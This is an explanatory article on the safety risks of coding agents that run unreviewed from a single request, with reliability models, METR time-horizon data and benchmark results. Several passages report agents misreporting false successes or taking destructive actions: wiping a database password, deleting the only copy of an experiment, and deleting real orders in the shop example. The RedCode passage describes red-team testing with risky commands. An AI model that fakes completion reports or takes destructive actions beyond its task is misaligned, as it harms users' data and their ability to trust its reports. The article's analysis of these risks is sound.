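# Safety risks when AI agents write and run code in one attempt without human review

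## What it means for an agent to write and run code in one attempt

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out programming tasks. It is built around a language model, a program that learned from large amounts of text and produces text in reply. The model works in many steps, calling tools such as a shell (where programmers type commands), a file editor or a web browser. After a person makes a request in ordinary language, the agent reads the project's files, writes code, runs it, reads the result, fixes errors and hands over the outcome. In a *one-shot run*, the agent does all of this autonomously from a single request, and the result goes into use without anyone reviewing the work along the way.

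One-shot runs save people time, but they let a model's mistakes take effect before anyone has checked them. Commands can delete files or change databases as soon as they run, and the agent delivers finished code that nobody has read.

### The model and the harness

A language model only produces text. The software around it gives it tools, runs the commands it writes and returns their output. Programmers call this software the *harness*. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and OpenHands are well-known examples. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as "a model plus a harness". In software testing, the word has an older meaning: the scripts that run a program and record how it behaves. AI researchers still use it for the software that runs a benchmark.

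*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) lists four things a harness must have. It needs a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation, because without one the system answers once and stops. It needs tools through which the model can perceive and change something outside itself. It needs context management, which chooses what text the model receives at each step. It also needs at least one control that works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions, such as a hard limit or a check in ordinary code, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the agent did what its report says.

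The harness also affects how well a model performs. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of 50 mobile-app programming tasks in one harness and 12% in another, though this is one task against six, so the exact ratio means little. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), Pan, Zou and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini completed 36% of the command-line tasks in the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 inside a harness built for a Claude model, and 57.3% inside Codex with the same working procedure written as plain instructions. A success or accident rate therefore describes a model in a particular harness.

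### One request, step by step

Suppose the owner of a small online shop types "remove the old test data from this application". The shop's database still contains some of the invented customers and orders that its developers added while they were building it.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes what Codex does with such a request. The harness joins it to standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working folder, and sends all of this to the model as one long text. The model's reply is either a closing message or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a closing message. For the shop, the run might go like this:

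1. The agent lists the project's files, opens the database settings and finds a table of customers.
2. It searches the table and finds 312 customers whose email addresses contain the word "test".
3. It writes a short script that deletes them, and runs it.
4. The database rejects the deletion, because existing orders still refer to those customers.
5. The agent reads the error message, rewrites the script so that it deletes the orders first, and runs it again.
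6. It runs the application's own tests, which pass, and ends with a message that it has removed 312 test customers and their orders.

The owner did nothing after typing the first sentence. The agent decided what counted as test data, which database to change and whether to make a copy first (it didn't). This run was short, but Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before returning control to the user. He adds that the main product of a run is often the changed state of the machine, and that the closing message only marks the end.

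Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same loop as gathering context, taking action and verifying results. According to the guide, the agent can run any command that the user could run from the terminal. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can rewind those edits, but the copies do not cover databases or other remote systems. In the shop, rewinding would restore the old version of the script but not the 312 deleted customers.

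### Two meanings of "one-shot"

Programmers also use "one-shot" for a *single generation*, in which a model writes code once and nobody executes or revises it before use. Pan and colleagues use "one-shot answer" this way and treat it as a degenerate case of an agent, with one call to the model and no action outside it. In the shop, a single generation would be a deletion script that the owner copies out of a chat window and runs on the live database. The owner would then have to deal with the error at step 4, whereas in a one-shot run the agent encounters that error and repairs the script itself.

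Findings about code written in a single generation do not carry over to agent runs, or the reverse. During a run, an agent can fix mistakes that a single generation would have left in place, but it also acts on the system from its first command. Code from a single generation has no effect until somebody runs it.

The usual measure of success, pass@1, applies to both. It is the share of tasks solved when each is attempted once. The best-known definition comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who wrote 164 small programming problems, called HumanEval, with an average of 7.7 tests each. A solution counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. To estimate the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, they generated n = 200 solutions per problem, counted the c correct ones and computed

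pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. They then averaged over the problems. The fraction is the chance that k solutions drawn at random all fail. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the plain share of correct solutions.

The score depends heavily on k. If 50 of 200 solutions to a problem are correct, pass@1 is 25% and pass@10 is about 95%. The model that Chen and colleagues tested solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. The higher figure assumes that someone has the right tests and uses them to pick a solution that passes. Pass@1 is the relevant measure for a person who delegates a task once and uses whatever comes back.

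When researchers apply pass@1 to agents, one attempt is a whole run, including any corrections the agent makes during it. Readers can't tell from the label alone which kind of attempt a score measures.

These are *functional tests*, which check that the code does what it should, and they are only as strict as their author makes them. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) re-scored models on HumanEval with many more tests per problem, and pass@1 fell by as much as 19.3% because the original tests had missed errors in the same code.

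### From code completion to unattended runs

At first, models normally generated code in a single attempt. GitHub Copilot brought code completion to a wide public from 2021. In code completion, a model suggests the next lines as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or rejects them. Chen and colleagues, whose model was the basis for Copilot, already considered it a security risk to run model-generated code unattended and built an isolated environment for their tests.

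*A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) says that agents for writing code emerged in 2023 because models that respond only once cannot test their code in the real environment or correct it. Code interpreters partly removed this limit by connecting the model to a live programming session, which sent error messages straight back to it.

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) argues that when an agent can execute code, evaluators must assess the effects of its actions as well as weaknesses in the code it writes. The benchmark has 4,050 test cases that ask an agent to execute something risky and 160 prompts that ask it to write malicious software. Each execution case runs in a container with prepared files and websites, and a script inspects the container afterwards. If the case involved deleting the system's password file, for example,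 the script checks whether the file is still there. Agents refused risky operations less often when the request came in ordinary language than when it came as code. However, the requests named the dangerous step outright, whereas an everyday request such as "remove the old test data" does not. The models tested are also long out of date, so the method of inspecting the machine after the run is now more useful than the scores.

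In February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" for programming without reviewing the model's code, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduces. He accepted every change and no longer read the diffs (the listings of changed lines). He was still present between rounds, but only to paste error messages back to the model without comment until the problem went away. He had throwaway weekend projects in mind.

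By February 2026, a person no longer had to act as messenger. Karpathy wrote that month that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Usage data show a more gradual change. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the 99.9th-percentile stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed near 45 seconds. Some multi-agent systems already ran for hours. By November 2026, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to an OpenAI figure reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

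### Revision, review and reach

People often speak of an agent as more or less autonomous, as if that were a single scale. At least three things vary independently.

*Revision* is how many times the code is rewritten before use. The shop's script was corrected once, but it could have been corrected thirty times or not at all. *Automatic revision* is when a model rewrites the code, guided by tests or further prompts, with no person involved between rounds.

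*Review* refers to whether a person looks at the agent's work. The owner might approve each command through a permission prompt before it runs, read a plan first, or see only the closing message. In *supervised iteration*, the agent generates code in rounds and a person checks it between them. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes an everyday case in which the agent adds a button to a web page, runs the tests and hands the page back for the user to check. A one-shot run leaves out the user's check.

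*Reach* is what the running code can affect. The agent might work on a copy of the shop's database inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits its access to files, networks and credentials. Or it might have the password to the live database.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers choose how much an agent acts without its user, and that this choice is separate from how capable the agent is and where it operates. It contrasts an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision with one that has many tools but often stops for feedback. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a similar separation in Codex, where the sandbox mode limits what commands can do and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. A user can switch off all approval requests in every sandbox mode, including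 one in which the agent can only read files. An unreviewed run can therefore be nearly harmless, while a person who approves every command may still be approving them on a live server. Comparing a supervised agent in a sandbox with an unsupervised one on a live system cannot show whether the supervision or the sandbox made the difference.

Human review is often partial. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, where a user was present, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Each prompt set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. More experienced users also relied less on manual approval. In the February 2026 data, newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the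 time, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions behind them. These figures don't measure one-attempt runs specifically. The study of 400,000 sessions excluded non-interactive use, where such runs fit most naturally, although Anthropic calls it a substantial share of activity.

### Three kinds of harm

The shop's run could go wrong in ways that call for different remedies.

The task may look finished when it isn't. Perhaps the settings file pointed to a practice copy of the database, so the agent cleaned the copy and reported success while the invented customers remained in the live shop. Macedo describes a cruder version, in which an agent hits an obstacle and reports a success that never happened. He considers polite instructions to the model the weakest control against this, and recommends ordinary code that compares the report with the actual state of the system, which in the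 shop would take one query to the live database.

Damage may occur while the code runs. A script that deletes orders from addresses containing "test" also deletes those of a real customer who writes from a firm called Contest Prints. The application's tests still pass because none of them covers this customer, and reading the script the next day does not restore the orders. Willison (2025) quotes the programmer Steve Yegge, who recounts giving an agent access to his live cloud systems, where it wiped a database password and locked his network. Most steps that agents take are far less serious. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic's business customers, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, though a Claude model made that judgement by looking at each call in isolation.

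A run can also go well and still deliver flawed code. For example, an agent might add a page that lets the owner delete test data but never checks who is using it. The page works, but anyone who finds its address can delete records months later. Sandboxing the run doesn't prevent this, because the flaw is in the code that will be used outside the sandbox. Functional tests also miss it, because they only confirm that the page deletes test data. Dong and colleagues count security holes among the defects that agents often leave in code and that such tests rarely cover.

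Finding the hole requires a *security test*, which checks that the software refuses what it should not allow, for example by requesting the deletion page without logging in. Researchers who run both kinds of test can report a *functional pass rate*, the share of all tasks for which the delivered code passes the functional tests, and a *secure pass rate*, the share for which it passes both the functional and the security tests. The secure pass rate can therefore never be higher than the functional pass rate. The shop's deletion page would count only towards the functional pass rate.

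## How small errors add up over a long run

The shop's agent needed six steps, but a larger job can take hundreds. Many of those steps build on earlier ones, so an agent that is nearly always right at each step can still fail most of its long runs. A simple probability model shows how quickly the chance of failure grows with the number of steps. Real agents differ from this model in several ways, some of which make failure less likely than the model predicts.

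### The basic model

Suppose a run contains n decisions, all of them must be right, and the agent gets each one right with probability p, however the others turned out. The chance that the first two are both right is p × p, and the chance that all n are right is

P(success) = p^n.

If errors are independent and any one of them makes the run fail, an agent that errs on average once in a hundred decisions completes a 50-decision run successfully about 60% of the time. Over 200 decisions, its success rate falls to 13%. To succeed in 90% of 200-decision runs, it would have to average only one error in about 1,900 decisions.

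Now add a reviewer, either a person or a program, who catches and repairs a share c of the errors before the agent builds on them. An error survives only if the agent makes it and the reviewer misses it, so the error rate per decision falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c), and

P(success) = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)]^n.

A reviewer who catches 80% of errors raises the success rate over 50 decisions from 60% to about 90%, while one who catches 14% raises it only to about 65%.

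The formula applies only when a caught error can still be repaired, so it doesn't cover irreversible actions. The shop's owner could correct the deletion script before it runs, but correcting it afterwards won't recover the data unless there is a backup. Suppose one error in ten is irreversible and the reviewer sees each step only after the agent has executed it. Even if the reviewer catches every error, an error rate of 0.1% per decision remains. The success rate over 50 decisions then can't exceed about 95%, and every failed run includes at least one irreversible error.

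### The half-life model

It is hard to count the decisions in a real task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used the time a person would need for the task instead. He proposed that an agent has a constant *hazard*: in each of those minutes it has the same chance of failing, however far it has already come. Success then halves with every additional stretch of length T:

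P(success) = 2^(−t/T),

where t is the length of the task and T is the length at which half the runs succeed. This is the p^n model with minutes in place of decisions. T works like the half-life of a radioactive atom, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

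If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length T, the longest task it can complete with success rate s is t = T × log₂(1/s). When T is 10 hours, the agent is 80% reliable on tasks of up to about 3.2 hours and 99% reliable on tasks of up to about 9 minutes. A headline figure of ten hours is therefore a poor guide to which tasks someone can safely hand over without checking the result.

### What METR's measurements show

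Ord took his data from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR gives agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can grade. It times skilled people on most of the same tasks, then fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

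Under the half-life model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. It was a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, and Ord considered that close enough given the noise. The gap widened in later models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for both horizons for GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives them for Claude Opus 4.5.

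| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, half-life model | 80% horizon, METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |

METR's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were even further apart, at 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes. In March METR corrected a mistake in its method. Cotra, who works at METR, puts the 50% horizon at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because few of the tasks were long enough to challenge the model.

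METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If an AI agent succeeds half the time on 40-hour tasks, the half-life model predicts that it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 13 hours. Using the ratio METR found between the 80% and 50% horizons for Claude Opus 4.5, that figure would be under four hours.

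Figures from inside companies show a similar gap. Under the half-life model, OpenAI's 46% success rate on delegated research tasks of two to four hours would correspond to 80% success on tasks of about 50 minutes. Ratios in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) imply that OpenAI's own central estimate for 80% success was about 12 minutes. Naam lists the objection that some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible, which would lower the success rate at every task length.

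METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. For Claude Opus 4.5, the half-life model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a METR-style curve through the two horizons in the table gives about seven seconds. Both figures are calculated rather than measured, as is the 9 minutes in the earlier example.

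### Why the half-life model falls short

Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant hazard, concluding in 2026 that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life" (quoted in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). He now thinks the hazard falls as a task goes on, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

Zhao shows that METR's curves can't establish this either, because they compare different tasks of different lengths, never the same task at two points. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 100 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half. The hazard within each task is constant. Yet across all the tasks, the 50% horizon is 4.9 hours and the 80% horizon is under 45 minutes, about a seventh as long. This is because the harder tasks produce failures even at short lengths, while nearly all the successes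 at long lengths are on the easier tasks. Zhao proves that a curve as flat as the recent ones is consistent with a constant, falling or even rising hazard within each task.

METR looked at repeated runs of GPT-5 on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, close to the length at which it is expected to succeed half the time (its 50% horizon). The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This suggests that its 50% success rate mostly reflects which tasks it can do.

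Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbed. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller advance than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are a factor of ten. The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in these times as large as the difference between two people would shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

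### At least once or every time

An agent that solves a task with probability p can look very reliable or very unreliable over k attempts, depending on what counts as success. If the attempts are independent,

P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)^k, and P(all succeed) = p^k.

For p = 0.8 and k = 5, the first is over 99.9% and the second is 33%.

The second figure applies when nobody reviews the results, because someone who delegates five different tasks and uses every result unread needs all five to be right. The 33% holds even if some tasks are easy and others hard, as long as they are a random draw from work on which the agent averages 80%. The first figure, like pass@k, depends on a reliable way to recognise the good attempt. It also assumes that failed attempts do no harm, but on the shop's live database, each of the five attempts could delete the wrong orders.

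Even with a way to choose among several runs, the gain is smaller than the formula gives. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small model called Scout to pick the best run. On Terminal-Bench, with five runs for each of 89 tasks, a single run succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, and Scout's choices succeeded 90.2% of the time. The rate would have been over 99.9% if the runs had been independent and the choice always perfect.

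When an agent repeats the same task, such as a nightly clean-up job, the results agree more often than they would if the runs were independent. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected under independence, according to Nguyen and Fithian's analysis as Zhao reports it. The chance that every run succeeds is therefore higher than p^k, where p is the success rate of a single run and k is the number of runs. But a task that fails once will often fail again, so rerunning it is a poor remedy.

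### Three objections to the basic model

Rahman and colleagues also provide the most detailed evidence on what happens during a long run. They collected 2,518 runs: 1,851 from Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line, 565 from SWE-bench, where they repair real software projects, and 102 from a set of biology analyses. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in each run. Language models then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench runs into types. The results bear on three assumptions behind p^n: that errors are independent, that they are never corrected, and that every step must succeed.

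Within a run, a step is much more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. In the software repairs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. At the command line, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Because mistakes cluster, more runs have no mistakes at all. With a 3.0% chance of a fresh mistake at each step, about 43% of software runs of average length (28 steps) would have none, compared with about 25% if the same total number of mistakes were scattered independently.

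Agents also repair some of their mistakes, but how often depends heavily on the setting. After a first mistake, they still solved the task in 72% of software runs but only 19% of command-line runs. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. In software repair, tests expose errors and confirm fixes, even if the agent never found the problem by reasoning. Adding these recovery rates to the basic model roughly doubles the expected success rate, from 43% to 84% for software and from 17% to 32% at the command line. These estimates are rough because some tasks are much harder than others.

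Agents seldom correct themselves without such feedback. When nothing had visibly broken, they noticed their first mistake in about one run in seven. Even if they repaired every mistake they noticed, they would only match the weak reviewer (c = 0.14).

Many steps can go wrong without consequences. If the shop's agent opens an irrelevant file, it loses a few seconds, but its choice of "test" as a search term determines which customers it removes. Rahman and colleagues therefore counted a step as a mistake only if the agent committed to something despite the evidence it already had against it, and the step led away from a solution. In the model, n is the number of consequential decisions, such as the choice of search term, and is smaller than the number of tool calls.

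However, a step can do damage without making the task fail. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Because the build passed its test, the run counts as a success under both the p^n model and METR's time horizons.

Another weakness of the model is that p may fall as the task gets longer, which would make the agent succeed less often than the model predicts. Zhao gave a small open language model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic in which every step used the previous result. When the task had 24 steps, it got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps began a 48-step task, it got them all right in only 573 of 800. A second language model showed a larger drop when tested at 48 and 96 steps. Most of the drop for Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers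 in the request, which added only 144 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). These were small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the drop may not carry over to coding agents, but the results show that a success rate measured on short tasks can be too optimistic for the same steps in a longer task.

### Where the decisive mistake occurs

In the part of their collection that Rahman and colleagues released as a benchmark, the first mistakes were spread over a wide range of steps, so a check at one fixed point would miss many of them. The share of mistakes that were new fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. The rest followed from earlier mistakes.

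Rejected commands and pointless repetitions were common and easy to see, but they usually followed from a false belief several steps earlier. In 46% of the runs that went wrong, the first mistake was in reasoning or planning. In the shop, the database rejected the command to delete the customers at step 4, but the bad decision came at step 2 and produced no error message.

Many such mistakes stay hidden until the end. In 38.5% of the runs with a first mistake, the agent never acknowledged having gone wrong. Of the failed software and command-line runs, 84.1% ended on a step that looked correct by itself. Most steps in any run are correct, so this figure is less alarming than it sounds, but it does mean that reading the end of a run reveals little. About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point and went wrong gradually.

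Language models are not yet dependable at finding where a run first went wrong. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to identify the first mistake in each run. The best accuracy was 26.8% for software repairs and 32.3% for command-line tasks, and accuracy fell as runs grew longer. Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters, did better than these much larger models after training on the annotated runs, which suggests that models can learn this skill.

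Some runs fail because of mistakes the agent makes before it writes any code. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) studied 163 bug fixes and new features from 31 real software projects. For each one, they reconstructed the unstated requirements and the plan that a developer had to work out. They compared these with the runs of three harnesses, each paired with six models. Of all runs, 46.7% failed mainly because the agent misjudged the requirements or the plan. These runs made up about two thirds of the failures.

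One request concerned a program that wrongly removed spaces when importing tab-separated files, but it did not mention that comma-separated files must keep their existing behaviour. An agent could write a clean fix for both formats and still be wrong. The tasks averaged 4.5 such unstated points, and missing them was the most common cause of failure. Zhou and colleagues derived the points partly from the developers' finished change, so the agents had to infer things that the developers may have settled in conversations that an agent in a one-shot run does not have. A misunderstanding at the start can pass through every later step, and the agent's own tests are likely to contain it too.

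## How often one run completes a complex software task

An agent can misunderstand a task and write tests that its faulty code passes, so evaluators need their own tests to measure how often a single run succeeds. In benchmarks that include such tests, the agent receives a description of a piece of software and works alone until it submits a result or runs out of time. The evaluators then test what it built. The best published results for complete success range from one program in 200 to 15 projects in 17, mostly because the benchmarks differ in the size of the software and in how recent the tested models are.

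### Web applications from a short description

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 descriptions of web applications, written as a customer without technical knowledge might write them. The applications include a habit tracker, a site for reserving parking spaces and a tool for approving purchases inside a company. The agent has up to five hours to build each one in a container with a terminal, a browser, a database and test versions of email and payment services.

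A second AI agent tests the finished application by opening it in a browser and clicking through a fixed list of *workflows*, and nobody reads the code. On a social network, for example, one workflow is to create an account, publish a post, comment on it and sign out. The 100 applications have 964 workflows, with 10,131 substeps in total. In the March 2026 paper, a workflow passed if at least 90% of its substeps succeeded, and an application's score was the share of its workflows that passed. Published scores are averages over the 50 applications in the test set.

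The best of 16 models, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored an average of 61.8%. The top five models built 250 applications in total, of which 22 passed every workflow and 32 passed none. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 71% of workflows in applications that needed no outside services, but only 30% in those that needed both email and payment services.

Tran and colleagues also classified the failed workflows in applications that started. In 46.7% of them, the agent had left out a feature specified in the description. Another 20.4% failed because of problems with sign-up, login or user roles, and 14.8% because the application blocked something it should have allowed. Wrong data in the database accounted for only 1.9%, but a grader that checks only the screen would miss some of these errors.

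An automatic grader makes mistakes too. Three people checked 18 of the applications by hand, and the grades from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the official grader, matched theirs on 86.4% of substeps. The three people agreed with each other on 88.6% to 93.6%. GPT-5.2's grades matched theirs on 36.1%, so using it as the grader would have produced very different scores. The agents' results also varied, and a user who asks once sees only one of the possible results. When three models each built the same six applications five times, most of the variation in scores came from differences between the applications rather than from the grading.

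### Why the top score fell in November

Scores rose quickly after March. In June, Vals AI, the company that runs the benchmark, reported in *Claude Fable 5* that the model scored 90.35%. In October, the leaderboard listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 92.39%. On 3 December, however, Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5.2 first at 83.52% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 second at 80.88%.

Claude Sonnet 5.5's score fell by 11.5 points because the grading changed, not because the model became worse. On 23 November, Vals AI replaced version 1.1 with version 1.1.1 and re-graded the applications that the models had already built. A workflow now passes only if every substep succeeds. Vals AI also repaired or removed impossible steps and added a second judge that discards failures caused by the testing agent. Those two changes should raise scores, so the stricter rule alone probably lowered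 the score by more than that.

No fixed adjustment converts old scores into new ones. Claude Fable 5's score fell by 15 points, from 90.35% to 75.30%, on the same applications. The 61.8% from March is comparable to the 90.35% and the 92.39%, which also use the 90% rule, but not to the 83.52%. In June, Vals AI said that no model had passed 20% six months earlier. Some of the rise since then may have come from the benchmark, because version 1.1 clarified the descriptions and improved the grader in February.

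Claude Fable 5.2's score of 83.52% is the average share of workflows it passed, not the share of applications it built correctly. The test set has about 9.5 workflows per application, so if workflows failed independently, the p^n model would give roughly 18% flawless applications. The real share is probably higher, because failures cluster in particular applications. In March, the top five models passed 55.6% of workflows on average, and 8.8% of their applications were flawless, while independence predicts well under 1%. We can't work out from the average how much higher the share is for Claude Fable 5.2.

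### Hidden tests and larger programs

Other benchmarks count a project as solved only if it passes every test. In *Zero2Repo*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) turned 17 open-source projects into written requirements. The agent receives the requirements, a list of the commands and functions the software must offer, an empty folder and two hours. It cannot reach code-hosting sites or install the original project. After the agent submits, the evaluators run hidden tests in a fresh container without a network connection. Before releasing a task, the researchers checked that a reference version passed all the tests and that versions with planted defects failed.

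On the leaderboard of 18 October, GPT-6 Astra in Codex had solved 15 of the 17 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 in the harness OpenCode had solved 14. Over all 18 combinations of model and harness, 134 of 306 runs succeeded. With only 17 tasks and one run of each, 15 successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 66% to 97%. The rate on unfamiliar software is probably lower, since the first 11 tasks come from well-known projects that the models have very likely seen in training. The harness also mattered, since GPT-6 Astra solved only 12 tasks in OpenCode, though some of that difference may be chance.

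*RepoZero* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on rewriting an existing library (a package of code that other programs use) in another programming language. It has 400 tasks from Python to JavaScript and 200 from C or C++ to Rust. The agent receives a specification of the library's functions and four worked examples, and its version must match the original's output character for character on hidden cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, completing 51.5% of the JavaScript tasks and 44.6% of the Rust tasks in OpenHands.

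In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) later ran newer models on a quarter of the RepoZero tasks. Claude Opus 5 completed 42.7% and GPT-5.4 completed 40.0%. These figures don't indicate a decline, because the study used different harnesses and a different sample of tasks.

Like Zero2Repo, *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) starts from an empty folder and a written specification, but all 104 of its tasks are Python libraries. The usual score is the average share of tests passed. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (November 2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 75.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 56.8%, compared with about 96% for both models on the bug repairs of SWE-bench Verified. On a sample of 26 NL2Repo tasks, Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 completed 57.7% of the libraries when it worked alone and 65.4% when it could start other agents to work in parallel.

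*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) sets much larger tasks. The agent gets a finished program and its manual, but not the source code, and must write new source code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg, with a median of 770 hidden tests per program. When the paper appeared on 6 May, none of the nine models tested had fully reproduced any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. Within a week, Lieret (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 had become the first model to solve one of the tasks.

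*FeatureBench* (2026) tests additions to existing software with 200 tasks from 24 open-source projects. Some tasks ask for a new feature within the project, while others ask for the same functionality from scratch. *FeatureBench* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 11.0% of the 200 tasks, compared with 74.4% on SWE-bench. The tasks are far larger than bug repairs, averaging about 800 lines of code compared with 32 for SWE-bench, according to *CODESPEC* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The *CODESPEC* method solved 28 tasks with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and Claude Code solved 23 with the same model.

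ProgramBench and FeatureBench tested older, weaker models, so their results are a poor guide to what GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would achieve.

### Nearly every test passed, half the projects complete

Claude Sonnet 5.5 made one attempt at each of the 17 Zero2Repo projects in OpenCode. It passed an average of 99.1% of the tests per project, but it completed only nine projects (52.9%) by passing every test. On the other eight, it passed between 92.8% and 99.7% of the tests.

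The two figures differ so much because each project has hundreds of tests, and most check behaviour that almost any serious attempt gets right. Forgetting a rule may cause only one or two tests to fail. Claude Opus 5.5's 99.7% comes from a project that passed 387 of 388 tests and therefore failed as a whole.

A single failed test can matter a great deal. Tomlparse, one of the Zero2Repo projects, reads settings files and must let other programs request exact decimal numbers. Computers usually store 0.1 as a binary fraction that is very slightly too large, and the hidden tests check that this rounding doesn't happen when the caller has requested exact values. An agent that overlooked this requirement would still pass nearly all the other tests. If an online shop used the resulting program to read its prices, its accounts could end up with small errors.

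The same gap appears in other benchmarks. The table's figures for NL2Repo-Bench, RepoZero and ProgramBench come from Li and colleagues' single-agent runs, and those for FeatureBench come from Wang and colleagues' method.

| Benchmark | Model | Average share of tests passed | Projects fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero2Repo | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.1% | 52.9% |
| NL2Repo-Bench | Claude Opus 5 | 88.4% | 57.7% |
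| NL2Repo-Bench | Kimi K3 | 87.9% | 57.7% |
| NL2Repo-Bench | GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 34.6% |
| RepoZero | GPT-5.4 | 71.2% | 40.0% |
| RepoZero | Claude Opus 5 | 64.9% | 42.7% |
| ProgramBench | GPT-5.4 | 53.5% | 0% |
| FeatureBench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49.9% | 14.0% |

The share of tests passed does not reliably show which model completes more projects. On NL2Repo-Bench, the shares passed by Kimi K3 and GPT-5.4 differed by less than two percentage points, but Kimi K3 completed 15 of the 26 libraries and GPT-5.4 completed 9. On RepoZero, Claude Opus 5 passed a smaller share of tests than GPT-5.4 but completed slightly more libraries.

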